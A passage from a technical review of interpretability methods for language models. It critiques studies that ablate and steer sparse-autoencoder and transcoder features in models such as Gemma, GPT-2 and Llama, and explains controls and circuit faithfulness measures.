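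A forum report from 2026 shows how much can depend on the choice between zero and mean ablation. Its author trained a dictionary on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and found a feature that was active when a word occurred for the second time. To find out where the feature got its information, the author ablated the layer's attention heads one by one. Zero-ablating head 3 cut the feature's activation by 57%, which made that head look like the source, but mean-ablating it raised the activation by 7%. The largest change under mean ablation was a 14% increase, from removing head 2, so no head looked like the source.

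The author says zero ablation created an unnatural state, which is plausible. But the average used for mean ablation came from the same test prompts, which all contained a repeated word. If head 3 supplied the same signal on every such prompt, the average would include that signal and mean ablation would leave it in place. The result covers one feature in one layer and doesn't settle which method was right, but it does show that the choice of prompts to average over matters. For a decision, these should include equal numbers of prompts with each answer, since an average over "accept" prompts alone would preserve most of the support for "accept".

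### Features that promote "Yes" in an introspection task

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) contains the closest published test of whether features that promote an answer drive it. The paper studies whether Gemma3-27B can detect a change to its own internal state. The researchers computed a vector for each of 500 concepts, such as "bread", by taking the residual stream at the end of "Tell me about bread" and subtracting an average over unrelated words. They added four times this vector at layer 37 of the model's 62 layers and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. It reported one in 38% of these trials on average, and in none of the trials without an injection.

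This decision is convenient to study because the prompt is the same with and without the injection, so the wording can't explain any difference in a feature's activity.

The features in this experiment come from transcoders rather than the sparse autoencoders discussed so far. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs a vector from that same vector, while a transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input. Each transcoder feature therefore describes one step of the MLP's computation, in terms of what the feature responds to and what it adds to the residual stream. Removing a transcoder feature removes only information that one MLP added, whereas removing a residual-stream feature can remove information that many earlier layers contributed.

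The researchers ranked the transcoder features after the injection by direct logit attribution to "Yes" minus "No" at the last token of the prompt. They then intervened on the 200 features that most favoured "Yes" and the 200 that most favoured "No", which they call gates. They use "ablation" to mean setting a feature to its value in the run without an injection, which is a form of resampling. This effectively removes a "Yes" feature that the injection had activated. Gates are most active without an injection and the injection suppresses them, so ablating a gate turns it back up. In the reverse test, called patching, the researchers gave features in an ordinary run the values they had in an injected run.

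| Features | Detection rate after a reset in injected runs | Detection rate after patching ordinary runs |
|---|---|---|
| 200 that most promote "Yes" | No meaningful change | Near zero |
| Fewer than 200 gates, which promote "No" | Falls from 39.5% to 10.1% | Rises to at most 25.1% |

These results come from 100 of the concepts, with ten trials each. The model answers "No" by default and reports an injection when something switches that default off. A researcher who listed the features that promote "Yes" would have missed this.

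Several of the "Yes" features are active on interjections of surprise and on casual transitions between sentences. Some of the model's replies have a similar tone. In one, the model began with "Oh... oh wow" before reporting a thought about chocolate. The features may shape that tone without affecting whether the model reports a detection. The top gate, by contrast, is active on tokens that precede an emphatic "no", as in "can't say no".

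The null result for the "Yes" features supports only a narrow conclusion. Resetting a feature removes only the part of its activity that the injection caused, so a feature that promotes "Yes" equally strongly with and without the injection would hardly change, even if the model needed it to say "Yes". The published measure is how often a judge model counted the reply as a detection, so a small change in the margin could have gone unnoticed. A residual-stream feature that promotes "Yes" might also have had a larger effect than these transcoder features.

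Still, the contrast with the gates is hard to dismiss, because the same intervention on a similar number of features in the same model had a large effect in one case and none in the other. The researchers found the gates with direct logit attribution only because they also looked at the negative end of the ranking. The method could sensibly be extended by ranking features by how much their attribution changes between two runs with different answers. A feature that stops supporting "No" would then rank near one that starts supporting "Yes".

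### Name features in GPT-2

In other cases, removing a feature that favours an answer does weaken that answer. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) trained a dictionary of 1,024 features on layer 9 of GPT-2 Small at the final token, using 2,000 sentences like those about Mary and John, with 16 different names in total. Every name had at least one feature with an average activation of 30 to 52 when that name was the right answer and 0 to 7 when it was the repeated name. Both names occur in every sentence, so these features don't just respond to a name being present.

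Removing one of the ten most selective features lowered the margin by 0.67 logits on average, on prompts where its name was the right answer. On other prompts it had almost no effect. Munigety then removed several features together and averaged over all prompts:

| Features removed | Average margin | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.71 | 100% |
| 1 | 3.60 | 98.4% |
| 5 | 3.47 | 98.4% |
| 10 | 3.32 | 98.4% |
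| 15 | 3.33 | 98.4% |

Accuracy fell only with the first removal, and 98.4% would correspond to one error in 64 prompts. Munigety concludes that the features contribute to the answer but are not necessary for it, and that the network has redundant routes to the answer.

The first half of that conclusion is well supported. The table is weaker evidence for redundancy, because the ten most selective features belong to ten different names. On any one prompt, only the feature for the right name should matter, so removing ten features mostly means removing one relevant feature and nine irrelevant ones. If each costs 0.67 logits when its name is the answer, and all 16 names are equally common, the expected average loss is

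$$\frac{10}{16}\times 0.67 = 0.42$$

The actual loss was 0.39. So the average effect is small because it is diluted across prompts, and it is little evidence of what would happen if one removed every feature that supports a single name. A better test would remove growing sets of features for "Mary" and measure the margin only on prompts where "Mary" is the right answer.

More selective features did not have larger effects when removed. Across the ten features, the correlation between selectivity and the effect of removal was −0.56. The two most selective features, for "Sid" and "Eve", had the smallest effects (0.34 and 0.30 logits), and the feature for "Jane", with middling selectivity, had the largest (1.16). Ten features are too few to establish a negative relationship, but these results are a reason not to rank candidate features by selectivity.

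Munigety also changed the sentence to the form "After Mary and John arrived at the store, it was John who handed a book to". The features remained strongly active, but the average effect of removing one fell from 0.89 logits to 0.42 (0.89 differs from 0.67 because it comes from a separate test). For "Sid", the effect fell from 0.85 to 0.08. A feature can therefore stay active for the same answer when the wording changes, even though the model relies on it less. It makes sense to repeat the ablation on each wording as well as check the activations.

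His dictionary is small, and he trained it only on sentences of this one form. Features from a general dictionary might behave differently. In the "keys" audit, for example, removing a feature from a general dictionary did not restore the right answers.

### A word detector can matter for its word

The name features depend on a name's role in the sentence, but a feature can have a causal effect without tracking anything as relevant as that. Cho, Wu and colleagues studied features that respond to a single word and its variants in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026). For the ablations, they selected features whose decoder direction was much closer to one token's input embedding than to any other token's. They ran the ablations at every layer for seven combinations of model and dictionary, a total of 208 layer conditions.

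One experiment ran each model on 4,096 pieces of web text, subtracted a single-word feature wherever it was active, and measured the change in the logit of the feature's word at those positions. The controls were other features from the same dictionary whose average activation was within a factor of two of the tested feature's. In 178 of the 208 conditions, removing single-word features lowered the word's logit significantly more than removing the controls did. Most of the exceptions were in Gemma-3-1B, where only 9 of 26 layers showed this effect with one of the two dictionaries.

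A significant effect may be very small. The median loss was between 0.002 and 0.027 logits in six of the seven combinations, and a loss of 0.027 lowers a word's odds by less than 3%. In Llama-3.1-8B the median was 0.37, which lowers the odds by about 31%. The effect also varied by type of word, with removal changing the logit by more than 0.1 for 58% of features that promote numbers, 38% of those that promote function words such as "the", and 13% of those that promote ordinary nouns.

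In the Gemma models, features in late layers mainly affected the output, while those in early layers had little effect on the output but disrupted the layers after them. Cho and colleagues measured this disruption by applying the logit lens to each later layer. In the table, GemmaScope is a published collection of dictionaries, and BatchTopK is a design that limits how many features are active on average.

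| Model and dictionary | Loss in the word's logit, first quarter of layers | Loss, last quarter of layers | Disruption of later layers, early compared with late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK | 0.006 | 0.182 | About 16 times |
| Gemma-2-2B, GemmaScope | 0.020 | 0.262 | About 7 times |
| Gemma-3-1B, BatchTopK | 0.070 | 0.229 | About 7 times |
| Gemma-3-1B, GemmaScope | 0.010 | 0.043 | About 4 times |

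Late features have fewer layers after them to disrupt, so part of the difference in the last column is unavoidable. Llama-3.1-8B doesn't follow the pattern for the output. Its largest average loss, 1.83 logits, was in layer 1, and the losses near the end were among the smallest.

Cho and colleagues also measured what they call recovery. Immediately after removing a feature, they applied the logit lens at the same layer and checked whether the word's rank was still within twice its earlier value. The rank stayed within that limit for 96% to 98% of features with the LlamaScope dictionaries, which they used on Llama-3.1-8B and a related DeepSeek model, and for 62% to 71% with the GemmaScope dictionaries, which they used on the Gemma-2 models. They infer that LlamaScope features are locally redundant, meaning other features in the layer still support the word.

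Recovery is measured before later layers run, so despite its name it doesn't involve any repair by them. The high figures also have a simpler explanation. Llama uses separate matrices for input and output, and Cho and colleagues chose features that point along the input embedding. The logit lens uses the output matrix, so removing such a feature should barely change the word's rank at that layer, whether or not other features support the word. The final logits fit this explanation, since the loss was largest in Llama, where the rank supposedly recovered. Later layers probably used the removed information in a way the lens could not detect. The LlamaScope results come only from models with separate matrices, so they can't distinguish the dictionary's influence from the model's.

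Comparisons within one model give better evidence that the dictionary matters. At layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B, removing the feature for "al" (as in "et al.") caused a drop of 0.38 logits with the GemmaScope dictionary and 2.72 with the BatchTopK dictionary. Repeating an ablation with another dictionary is therefore a useful check that takes little effort.

A feature that only detects a word can still be causally needed for predicting that word. So if removing a feature that promotes "accept" lowers the logit of "accept", the feature may still do nothing except register the word. Cho and colleagues measured the logit at the position where the feature was active. For a feature that is active on the word itself, this is the score for the same word coming again immediately. They did not measure the feature's effect on an answer several tokens later or on the margin between two answers, so a study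 of a decision has to measure both.

### When removal has no effect

A null result may mean that the model doesn't use the feature, but there are several other explanations.

The model may have redundant features. Suppose that either of two features is enough to produce a margin of 1.5 for "accept", and that without both the margin is −0.5. Removing either one changes nothing, although together they determine the answer. The effect of a feature $B$ only appears once $A$ is gone:

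$$\Delta_{B\mid A} = M_{\text{without } A} - M_{\text{without } A \text{ and } B}$$

Here $\Delta_{B\mid A}$ is 2.0, while removing $B$ alone gives 0. The remedy is to remove related features in growing groups and remeasure each feature with the others already removed. Ahmad and colleagues cite earlier work that finds backup components by the same method.

In the introspection study, the researchers identified features between the injection and the gates that they call evidence carriers, each of which responds to some kinds of injected vector. Resetting the top-ranked carriers lowered detection only modestly, while resetting all 441,000 lowered it from 38.6% to 13.8%. The researchers also measured the activation of the top gate. Resetting all the carriers that feed this gate roughly doubled its activation, and resetting just the top 5% raised it substantially. An effect too small to see in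 the answer may therefore be visible in an intermediate step.

A dictionary may also split one concept among several features. Sometimes the split is easy to recognize. Chanin and colleagues found one feature for words that begin with a lowercase "l" and another for words that begin with a capital "L". Removing only one would understate the importance of the first letter. Absorption is harder to notice. When they asked Gemma-2-2B for the first letter of words, a layer 3 feature was active on most words beginning with "s" but not on "short", where a separate feature for that word was active instead.

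The "short" feature's decoder direction contained some of the "starts with S" direction found by a linear probe. Its alignment with the probe's direction was about a fifth of the main feature's, but the "short" feature was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount of that direction. Removing it lowered the margin for "S" over the other letters far more than removing any other feature did. After Chanin and colleagues took the probe's direction out of the feature, removing the rest had no significant effect.

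Training favors absorption because it penalizes active features, and one feature can rebuild the vector as well as two. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every dictionary they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones. Removing the "starts with S" feature on "short" would subtract exactly zero because the feature is inactive there, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the model didn't use the first letter.

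The remedy is to remove the concept's direction instead of a single feature. One trains a linear probe to detect the concept, scales its direction $p$ to length 1, and computes

$$x' = x - (x\cdot p)\,p$$

Projecting out $p$ removes the concept's component along $p$ from all features and from the autoencoder's error, which ordinary feature ablation leaves in place. The direction may overlap with other concepts, so this test also needs controls, such as removing a component of the same length along random directions.

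A third explanation is that later layers compensate. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* tested single attention heads by resample ablation, on the 2% of tokens where each head had its largest direct effect. In many cases, later layers made up for part of the lost effect, but the amount varied across heads and prompts. Single features may behave differently because they are usually smaller components than heads.

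Part of the compensation can come from the final normalization. Suppose a feature contributes 1.6 to the margin before rescaling and everything else contributes 6.4. If the final vector has a root-mean-square size of 4, the margin is 2.0, of which the feature supplies 0.4. If removing the feature also reduces the vector's size to 3.8, the remaining margin is 6.4 / 3.8 = 1.68 instead of 1.6. The margin therefore falls by 0.32 instead of 0.4, so about a fifth of the feature's contribution seems to disappear even though no later layer has changed its output.

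One can detect compensation by comparing the feature's total effect with its direct effect, which is computed with the later layers and the normalization held fixed. Recording each later layer's contribution to the margin with and without the feature shows whether removing the feature made that layer stop opposing the answer (erasure) or start supporting it (self-repair).

Removing a feature may also leave the answer unchanged because it was removed in the wrong place. In Gemma-2-2B, ablations at the word itself had little effect on the first-letter answer after layer 17, because attention had already moved the information to the final token. Testing earlier layers and removing the feature at every position where it is active addresses this problem.

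### When removal changes the answer

Removing a feature can change the answer a lot by damaging the model's computation in general. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) explains that even a component irrelevant to the task writes to the shared stream, so zero ablation can push later layers that do matter into an unfamiliar state. Replacing the component's output with a mean or resampled value makes this less likely.

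The random controls also test for damage. In Cho and colleagues' experiments they had almost no effect, with median changes of about 0.001 logits or less, so removing one ordinary feature rarely does general harm. Removing hundreds might, so experiments that do this should also test an ability that the features are not supposed to affect. The introspection study did this by making the model begin its reply as if it had detected a thought and then name the concept. Resetting the gates reduced its success at naming by a fifth, from 57.7% to 46.2%, but reduced detection by three quarters, which suggests that the gates' effect was fairly specific to detection.

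One weakness of random features as a control is that they don't point toward the answer. Removing almost any feature that promotes "accept" will therefore lower the logit of "accept" more than removing a random feature will. Cho and colleagues added a stricter comparison with features whose decoder directions were as close as possible to the same word's embedding. In layer 1 of Llama-3.1-8B, removing these controls lowered the word's logit by 1.32 on average, compared with 1.91 for the single-word features, so more than two thirds of the apparent effect was not specific to single-word features. The equivalent test for a decision compares a candidate feature with other features that have a similar direct logit attribution to the same answer.

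Even a real and specific effect may come from the loss of information about the input. Removing the feature that detects "accept" in the question may make the model lose the information that "accept" is a permitted answer. Removing the feature that holds the policy may make the model decide as it would without the policy in the prompt. The margin would fall in both cases, even though neither feature represents the choice.

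One remedy is to ask another question about the same content, such as what the policy says about renewals. If removing the feature also spoils that answer, the feature probably represents the policy. A more precise remedy is to choose the resampled value from the crossed prompts. Suppose a policy feature has an activation of 8.1 on the original prompt, 7.9 when the price rises and the model declines, and 0.3 when there is no policy but the manager wants to keep the supplier. Replacing 8.1 with 7.9 should leave the margin almost unchanged, while replacing 8.1 with 0.3 should lower the margin if the model uses the policy. For a feature that represents the choice, the value from the price-rise prompt should lower the margin and the value from the manager prompt should not.

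A late-layer feature that only promotes the word "accept" would give the same results on these prompts as a feature that represents the choice. The "yes or no" version of the prompt distinguishes the two, because removing the feature that only promotes "accept" should not affect a yes-or-no answer.

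## Strengthening a feature and watching the answer

Ablation can't test a feature that is inactive on the prompt, and it can miss a feature's effect when other features compensate for its loss. Steering avoids both problems because it raises the feature's activation above its natural value. If this changes the model's answer from "decline" to "accept", the feature can influence the output. But it may do so only by making the word "accept" more likely, whatever the model had decided.

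### How to steer

The procedure is the same as for ablation, except that one adds some amount of the feature's direction instead of subtracting its contribution. At the chosen token positions, one replaces $x$ with

$$x' = x + \alpha\,d_i$$

and repeats the run with several strengths $\alpha$. For the random controls, one adds a vector of the same length at the same positions.

Researchers choose $\alpha$ in different ways, so their numbers are not comparable. Some add a fixed amount, and others add a number of standard deviations of the feature's activation. Templeton and colleagues set features to a multiple of their maximum activation. When they set a feature for transit infrastructure to five times its maximum, Claude 3 Sonnet's advice for getting to a nearby grocery store changed from walking to walking across a bridge.

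Strengths near the natural range are the most informative about ordinary behaviour, because adding a very large vector also weakens everything else in the residual vector. Models such as Gemma and Llama rescale the residual vector to a standard size before passing it to each attention layer and MLP. Suppose the added vector is twice as long as the residual vector and perpendicular to it. The sum is $\sqrt{1 + 2^2} \approx 2.24$ times as long as the original, so after rescaling, the information already in the vector has 45% of its usual strength. The random controls show how much of the effect comes from this disruption.

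The choice of position matters just as much, since only a push at the answer position can have a direct effect.

The results should include three measures. The change in the margin between "accept" and "decline" is the most sensitive. The share of answers that change, counted separately for each direction, shows whether the margin shifted enough to affect the decision. The third measure is fluency, because the margin can be calculated even when the model would write neither answer. Recording the total probability of the two answers and reading some of the replies helps detect this.

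### Changing the word but not the choice

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, steered a feature in layer 29 of Llama-3.1-8B that has the automatic label "references to coffee" but activates on the token "coff", including in "coffin". They gave the model a sentence about a funeral at which five people "lowered the", and the model continued with a coffin. When they pushed the feature down with a coefficient of −20, the model wrote about a casket instead.

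The intervention changed the word the model used but not the meaning of its answer. If the model had been limited to two answers, "coffin" and "flag", the same intervention might have produced "flag", and the feature would have appeared to determine the model's interpretation of what the people were lowering.

The main difficulty with steering features that promote an answer is that steering can change the answer by adding to its logit directly. At the answer position, this direct effect is approximately the feature's direct logit attribution, with $\alpha$ in place of the natural activation. Suppose a feature adds 0.2 logits to the margin for "accept" per unit of activation, and the model declines an offer with a margin of −3. Raising the activation by 20 adds 4 logits, so the margin rises to +1 and the probability of "accept" to 73%. The model's representation of the price rise, and whatever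 it computed from that, could be unchanged.

Steering any feature with a positive score for "accept" will, at some strength, make the model answer "accept", unless later layers cancel the effect. This is true even of a feature that is never active on such prompts. A researcher who selects features because they promote "accept" and then steers them strongly at the answer position is therefore almost certain to get a positive result.

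### Separating the two

One remedy is to swap the answer labels. Let $\Delta_1$ be the change in the logit of "1" minus that of "2" when "1" means accept, and $\Delta_2$ the same change when "2" means accept. Then

$$\text{token part} = \frac{\Delta_1 + \Delta_2}{2}, \qquad \text{choice part} = \frac{\Delta_1 - \Delta_2}{2}$$

If $\Delta_1$ is 2.4 and $\Delta_2$ is −1.6, the token part is 0.4 and the choice part is 2.0, so most of the effect depends on what the label means. A feature that just promotes "1" would have equal $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ and a choice part of zero. A feature that only promotes the word "accept" should have little effect on either number.

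Asking for the answer in different words also helps. An arbitrary code, such as "blue" for accept and "green" for decline, is a stricter test than a synonym such as "approve", because a feature that promotes "accept" probably promotes "approve" too.

A more direct control compares the feature with a push along the answer's own output direction. Write $w = g\odot(u_A - u_B)$ and split the decoder direction into a part along $w$ and the rest:

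$$d_\parallel = \frac{d_i\cdot w}{w\cdot w}\,w, \qquad d_\perp = d_i - d_\parallel$$

Apart from the final rescaling, steering with $d_\parallel$ has the same direct effect on the margin as steering with the whole feature, and steering with $d_\perp$ has none. The earlier "yes" feature has the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0), and $w$ is (0.8, −0.4, 0), so $d_\parallel$ = (0.16, −0.08, 0) and $d_\perp$ = (0.44, 0.88, 0). In this example, $d_\perp$ has 98% of the feature's length but no direct effect on the margin.

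If $d_\perp$ moves the margin nearly as much as the whole feature does, the feature works mainly through later layers. If $d_\parallel$ alone accounts for the effect, steering has shown only that pushing the output directly toward an answer makes that answer more likely. This control is easiest to interpret near the end of the model. When the feature is in an earlier layer, the layers after it may also respond to $d_\parallel$, so the effect of $d_\parallel$ may not be direct.

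One can also steer at the question instead of the last position. The direct effect is then exactly zero, so any change in the margin must come from later layers reading the altered tokens. A change still wouldn't show that the feature represents the choice. Strengthening a policy feature on the policy sentence could make the model accept by giving the policy more weight. Strengthening a feature that detects the word "accept" where that word appears could make attention heads more likely to copy it. Swapping the labels while steering at the question would help distinguish these cases.

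### An audit of multiple-choice answers

Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, took several of these precautions in a large test of whether features that predict a wrong answer also cause it. They used the instruction-tuned 1B and 4B versions of Gemma 3 and eight datasets covering subjects such as common sense, misconceptions, science, medicine and fact-checking. Each question appeared in three templates and up to four answer orders, with the model answering immediately, reasoning first or explaining afterwards, for a total of about 1.47 million prompts. They defined the margin as the logit of the right letter minus the highest logit among the wrong letters.

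The features did predict errors. At the last token of the prompt, classifiers that used them separated wrong answers from right ones with an average AUC of 0.715. To find out which features might merely reflect the format, Nourbakhsh and colleagues gave each one four scores:

- how much its activation depends on which letter is correct, with the question and template held fixed
- how much it depends on the template, with the question and answer order held fixed
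- how much it varies when the answers change places
- how strongly it is associated with the text, such as its length, category or vocabulary

They converted each score to a percentile among the features tested in the same setting, and rejected any feature whose highest percentile was above 80. Candidates also had to be active on enough prompts, predict consistently and have evidence from at least two datasets. Of the 81,304 candidates found without using the right answer, 2,205 qualified, and the 300 with the best evidence went on to the next stage.

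From these they chose 55 by contrastive direct logit attribution. They scored each feature by multiplying its alignment with the two letters by its highest activation anywhere in the relevant part of the prompt, then kept features that pointed consistently toward the right or wrong letter and some with large effects in both directions. If a feature is active on the question, this product doesn't measure a real direct effect, so it is best understood as a rough way to shorten the list.

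They then intervened on one feature at a time in prompts that required an immediate answer. For each feature, they took up to ten test prompts on which it was most active and set its activation to zero, to its mean, or to one, two or four standard deviations above its natural value. The controls were random features active on the test prompts.

They also adapted an earlier method, HalluSAE, which selects features by direct logit attribution at the last token and trains a classifier to predict errors. The table gives the average absolute change in the margin.

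| Position | Features | Interventions | Margin change | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | Selected | 2,500 | 0.154 | 2 | 9 |
| Last prompt token | Random | 9,950 | 0.237 | 18 | 22 |
| Last prompt token | HalluSAE | 3,650 | 1.760 | 5 | 9 |
| Question | Selected | 21,110 | 0.158 | 16 | 17 |
| Question | Random | 15,150 | 0.135 | 1 | 9 |
| Answer options | Selected | 20,170 | 0.216 | 19 | 19 |
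| Answer options | Random | 13,395 | 0.159 | 7 | 4 |

Across the question and the options, the selected features moved the margin by 0.187 on average, compared with 0.146 for the random ones. The difference is probably real but small (95% interval 0.014 to 0.067). A change of 0.187 would shift a 50–50 choice to about 55–45. After adjusting for the size of the intervention and other differences between the groups, the advantage was clear only in the options. At the last token, the only position where direct logit attribution describes a possible effect, the selected features did worse than the random ones.

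Strengthening the selected features rarely changed the answer. It did so in 102 of 41,280 interventions on the question and options: 35 from wrong to right, 36 from right to wrong, and 31 from one wrong letter to another. The selected features corrected 0.189% of initially wrong cases, compared with 0.058% for random features. But the five interventions on the same feature and prompt are not independent. The 35 corrections come from 14 combinations of feature and prompt, while the random features' 8 corrections come from 8 combinations. When each combination counts only once, the rates are roughly 0.38% and 0.29%. Most of the threefold advantage therefore comes from selected features correcting the same prompt under several interventions.

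The direction of the effect was also inconsistent across formats. A feature that supports the content of an answer should move the margin the same way when that answer moves from option A to option C. The selected features were not detectably more likely than random features to keep the same direction across answer orders or templates. Strengthening a feature further did not reliably increase its effect. The average change rose from 0.164 at one standard deviation to 0.268 at four, but the size of the change increased at every step for only 51.8% of the combinations.

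HalluSAE's features had much larger effects on the margin, but didn't correct errors at a detectably higher rate. They changed the correct letter's probability by only about half a percentage point on average, so the large shifts must have occurred mostly where the model strongly favoured one answer. Of the 711 features HalluSAE's classifiers used, 679 (95.5%) failed the artefact screen in every setting where they were selected.

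That percentage should be compared with a baseline. By construction, a fifth of all features exceed the 80th percentile on any one score, and if the four scores were independent, 59% would exceed it on at least one. HalluSAE's features were also active on 58% of prompts at the median, compared with about 0.13% for the selected features, so their activations had far more chances to vary with the format. The figure is still high enough to cast doubt on the method's features, but it doesn't mean that 95.5% of them represent only format.

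This is good evidence that a feature can predict errors or move the logits without causing errors. It is weaker evidence about decisions in general, because the models are small, the interventions changed one feature at a time in only two layers of each model, and the selection started from features that predict errors. It might therefore have missed features that help the model choose correctly.

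### Features for known and unknown names

Steering has produced more convincing results for features that researchers selected by their role in the prompt rather than by an answer word. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) studied how a model comes to decline questions it lacks the knowledge to answer. They asked Gemma 2 about several attributes of basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two attributes right and as unknown if it got them all wrong.

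For each of the four entity types, they scored every feature by the share of known names on which it was active minus the share of unknown names on which it was active, measured at the last token of the name. They chose the feature with the highest minimum score across the four types, and reversed the subtraction to find one for unknown names. They excluded features that were active on more than 2% of random tokens. The best features were in the middle layers, and the one for unknown names was active on "Michael Joordan" but not on "Michael Jordan".

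The experiment used features found in the base model to steer the chat version on 100 questions about unknown entities of each type. Steering added the feature's direction at the last token of the name and at the tokens that mark the end of the user's message. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made Gemma-2-2B decline almost every question, and also made it decline to give LeBron James's birthplace. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly.

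Ferrando and colleagues also used ten random features as controls, at the same layer and strength. These matter because the strength was about twice the length of the residual vector, the case in which everything else in a perpendicular vector falls to 45% of its usual strength. In a separate test, they removed the unknown-name direction $d$ (scaled to length 1) from every weight matrix that writes to the residual stream:

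$$W' = W - W\,d\,d^{\top}$$

where each row of $W$ is a vector that the matrix can write. Refusals became much less common. Steering had shown that the direction can produce a refusal, and this shows that the model's ordinary refusals depend on it as well.

The main steering test steered at the end-of-message tokens, which come just before the reply, so part of the steering may have directly promoted the opening words of a refusal, such as "Unfortunately". Two further experiments avoid this problem by steering only at the name.

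In the first of these, the unknown-name feature reduced later heads' attention to the name, even when it was a known name. The known-name feature increased that attention. Some of these heads normally extract facts about an entity and move them to the end of the prompt, so the model may decline to answer partly because the facts no longer reach the end of the prompt.

In the other experiment, the model answered "yes" or "no" to whether it was sure it knew the entity. Strengthening the unknown-name feature lowered the margin for "yes" on known names, and strengthening the known-name feature raised it slightly on unknown ones. The unknown-name feature affected both a full-sentence refusal and a one-word answer without a direct route to either, which is hard to explain if it just promotes a particular word.

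The most natural interpretation is that the feature holds evidence about whether the model recognizes the name, and later layers use this evidence to determine whether the model answers. The effects were weaker in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B.

### Documents or memory

In *Sparse Latents Steer Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Xin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) studied whether a model answers from a document in its prompt or from memory, and whether it answers at all. They gave Llama-3.1-8B questions with a relevant or an irrelevant document and told it to write "Unknown" if the document had no relevant information.

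They compared how often each feature was active at the last token of the prompt in 500 cases of each behaviour. From every layer, they selected the features whose frequencies differed by more than 0.3, or those with the largest differences if fewer than three qualified. They limited the strength to between 1 and 80, tuned it for each feature on separate questions, and tested each feature on 300 questions per goal. As controls, they used equal numbers of random features from the same layers.

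The selected features had higher success rates than the random ones in all four directions. Many reached nearly 100% when the goal was to make the model answer from the document, whether it had previously answered from memory or declined. These features can't be working by promoting one answer word, because the answer in the document is different for each question. A feature that makes the model answer "Royal Mail Ship" to one question and something else to the next must affect where the answer comes from.

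However, a reply counted as document-based if its words overlapped enough with the document, so copying an irrelevant phrase could count as success. These features may therefore control copying more than any judgment about which source to trust.

Refusal is different because the answer is always "Unknown", and a feature could produce it just by promoting that word. Xin and colleagues tested this by instructing the model to write "NULL" instead. They used eleven features that had produced "Unknown" at least 90% of the time. The five from layers 12 to 19 transferred to the new word much better than the six from layers 22 to 31, whose success rates mostly fell to about zero.

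For example, the model was given a document about infrared remote controls and asked what IRC stands for. Steering a layer-15 feature produced "NULL", as the new instruction required. Steering a layer-29 feature still produced "Unknown", and steering one in layer 31 made the model repeat "Unknown" over and over. If the instruction's wording hadn't been changed, all three would have looked like features for refusing to answer.

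Failing the test doesn't always mean a feature promotes one word. Another feature in layer 31 produced "None of above", which is arguably a refusal. The layer 22 feature produced repetitive nonsense, perhaps because a strength tuned on the old prompt was too high for the new one.

Xin and colleagues looked at four attention heads that copy text from the prompt. Features that induced refusal moved these heads' attention from the document to the word "Unknown" in the instruction, while four random features caused no significant change. The features that passed this test may therefore make the model copy whatever refusal word the instruction contains. One could check this by having the prompt describe the refusal word without including it, for example as "the capital of France".

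### What proved fragile in Llama 3.1

Strong results for selected features don't tell us how a typical feature behaves. Ronge and colleagues tried to reproduce the steering results of Templeton and colleagues on Llama-3.1-8B, using published dictionaries for all 32 layers. They reproduced the basic effect. Given the prompt "My favorite drink is", the unsteered model wrote about a margarita. When they steered a coffee feature in layer 18 with a coefficient of 2, the model wrote about coffee instead. A negative coefficient removed coffee from a sentence about a Swedish breakfast.

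But the results depended heavily on strength. With a coefficient of 1 on a tennis feature, the model's favourite sport changed from baseball to soccer, and only a coefficient of 2 produced tennis. A feature for coffee's effects on health produced coffee at 5, but hot tea at 6 and 8, where the grammar also began to fail. A feature labelled as about pigeons and airborne topics changed the model's example of a bird from a hummingbird to an American robin at every reported strength.

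Some of this may come from how they measured the effect. Each example is a single continuation sampled with a fixed random seed, so a small change in probability could replace one sport with another. The logit of "tennis" might have risen steadily and only exceeded those of the other sports at 2. Measuring the differences between the sports' logits would have settled this.

Ronge and colleagues also describe the coefficient as a multiple of the feature's own activation in the main text, but as a multiple of the feature's direction in an appendix. The difference matters when the feature is inactive, because multiplying its activation leaves it at zero.

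A feature's label also did not always predict what steering it would do. A feature with a label about exposure to hazards also activated on "exposure" in photography, and pushing it down removed the word from a passage about camera settings. Three features in different layers had the identical label "references to coffee", but activated on different words and had different effects when steered. Ronge and colleagues note that their examples are not representative, so the examples show that such failures are easy to find, but not how common they are.

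They also found that steering worked best in the middle layers, tended to cause chaotic output in early layers and had little effect in late ones. This seems to conflict with Xin and colleagues, who produced refusals very effectively by steering in the last three layers. Differences in steering strength may explain this. Xin and colleagues tuned the strength for each feature separately and went up to 80. Residual vectors also usually grow with depth, so steering at the same strength makes a relatively smaller change in a later layer. Finding no effect at one layer and one strength is therefore weak evidence that a feature plays no part in the answer.

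## Tracing the route from the prompt to the answer

Ablation and steering can show that a feature affects an answer, but not what activated it or which later features passed its effect on. Finding that out requires tracing the connections from the prompt to the answer. Researchers usually call these traced connections a circuit. A diagram of connected features can look convincing even when it explains little of the model's choice, so calling it a circuit requires separate evidence.

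### What a decision circuit has to do

A circuit should reproduce the choice without help from the rest of the model. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, measure this as faithfulness. They set everything outside the circuit to its average value, record the margin, and compute

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{M_{\text{circuit}} - M_{\text{none}}}{M_{\text{model}} - M_{\text{none}}}$$

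Here $M_{\text{model}}$ is the margin in the ordinary run, $M_{\text{circuit}}$ is the margin when only the circuit varies with the prompt, and $M_{\text{none}}$ is the margin when everything is at its average. A score of 1 means the circuit reproduces the full margin.

A circuit should also leave little out. The completeness score uses the same formula as faithfulness, but sets the circuit to its average values and lets everything else run, so the ideal is 0. Suppose the margin for "accept" is 3.0 in the ordinary run, 0.2 with everything averaged, and 2.72 with only the circuit running. Faithfulness is then 0.9. If the margin is 2.16 with only the circuit averaged, the completeness score is 0.7, so the model has another route to the same answer.

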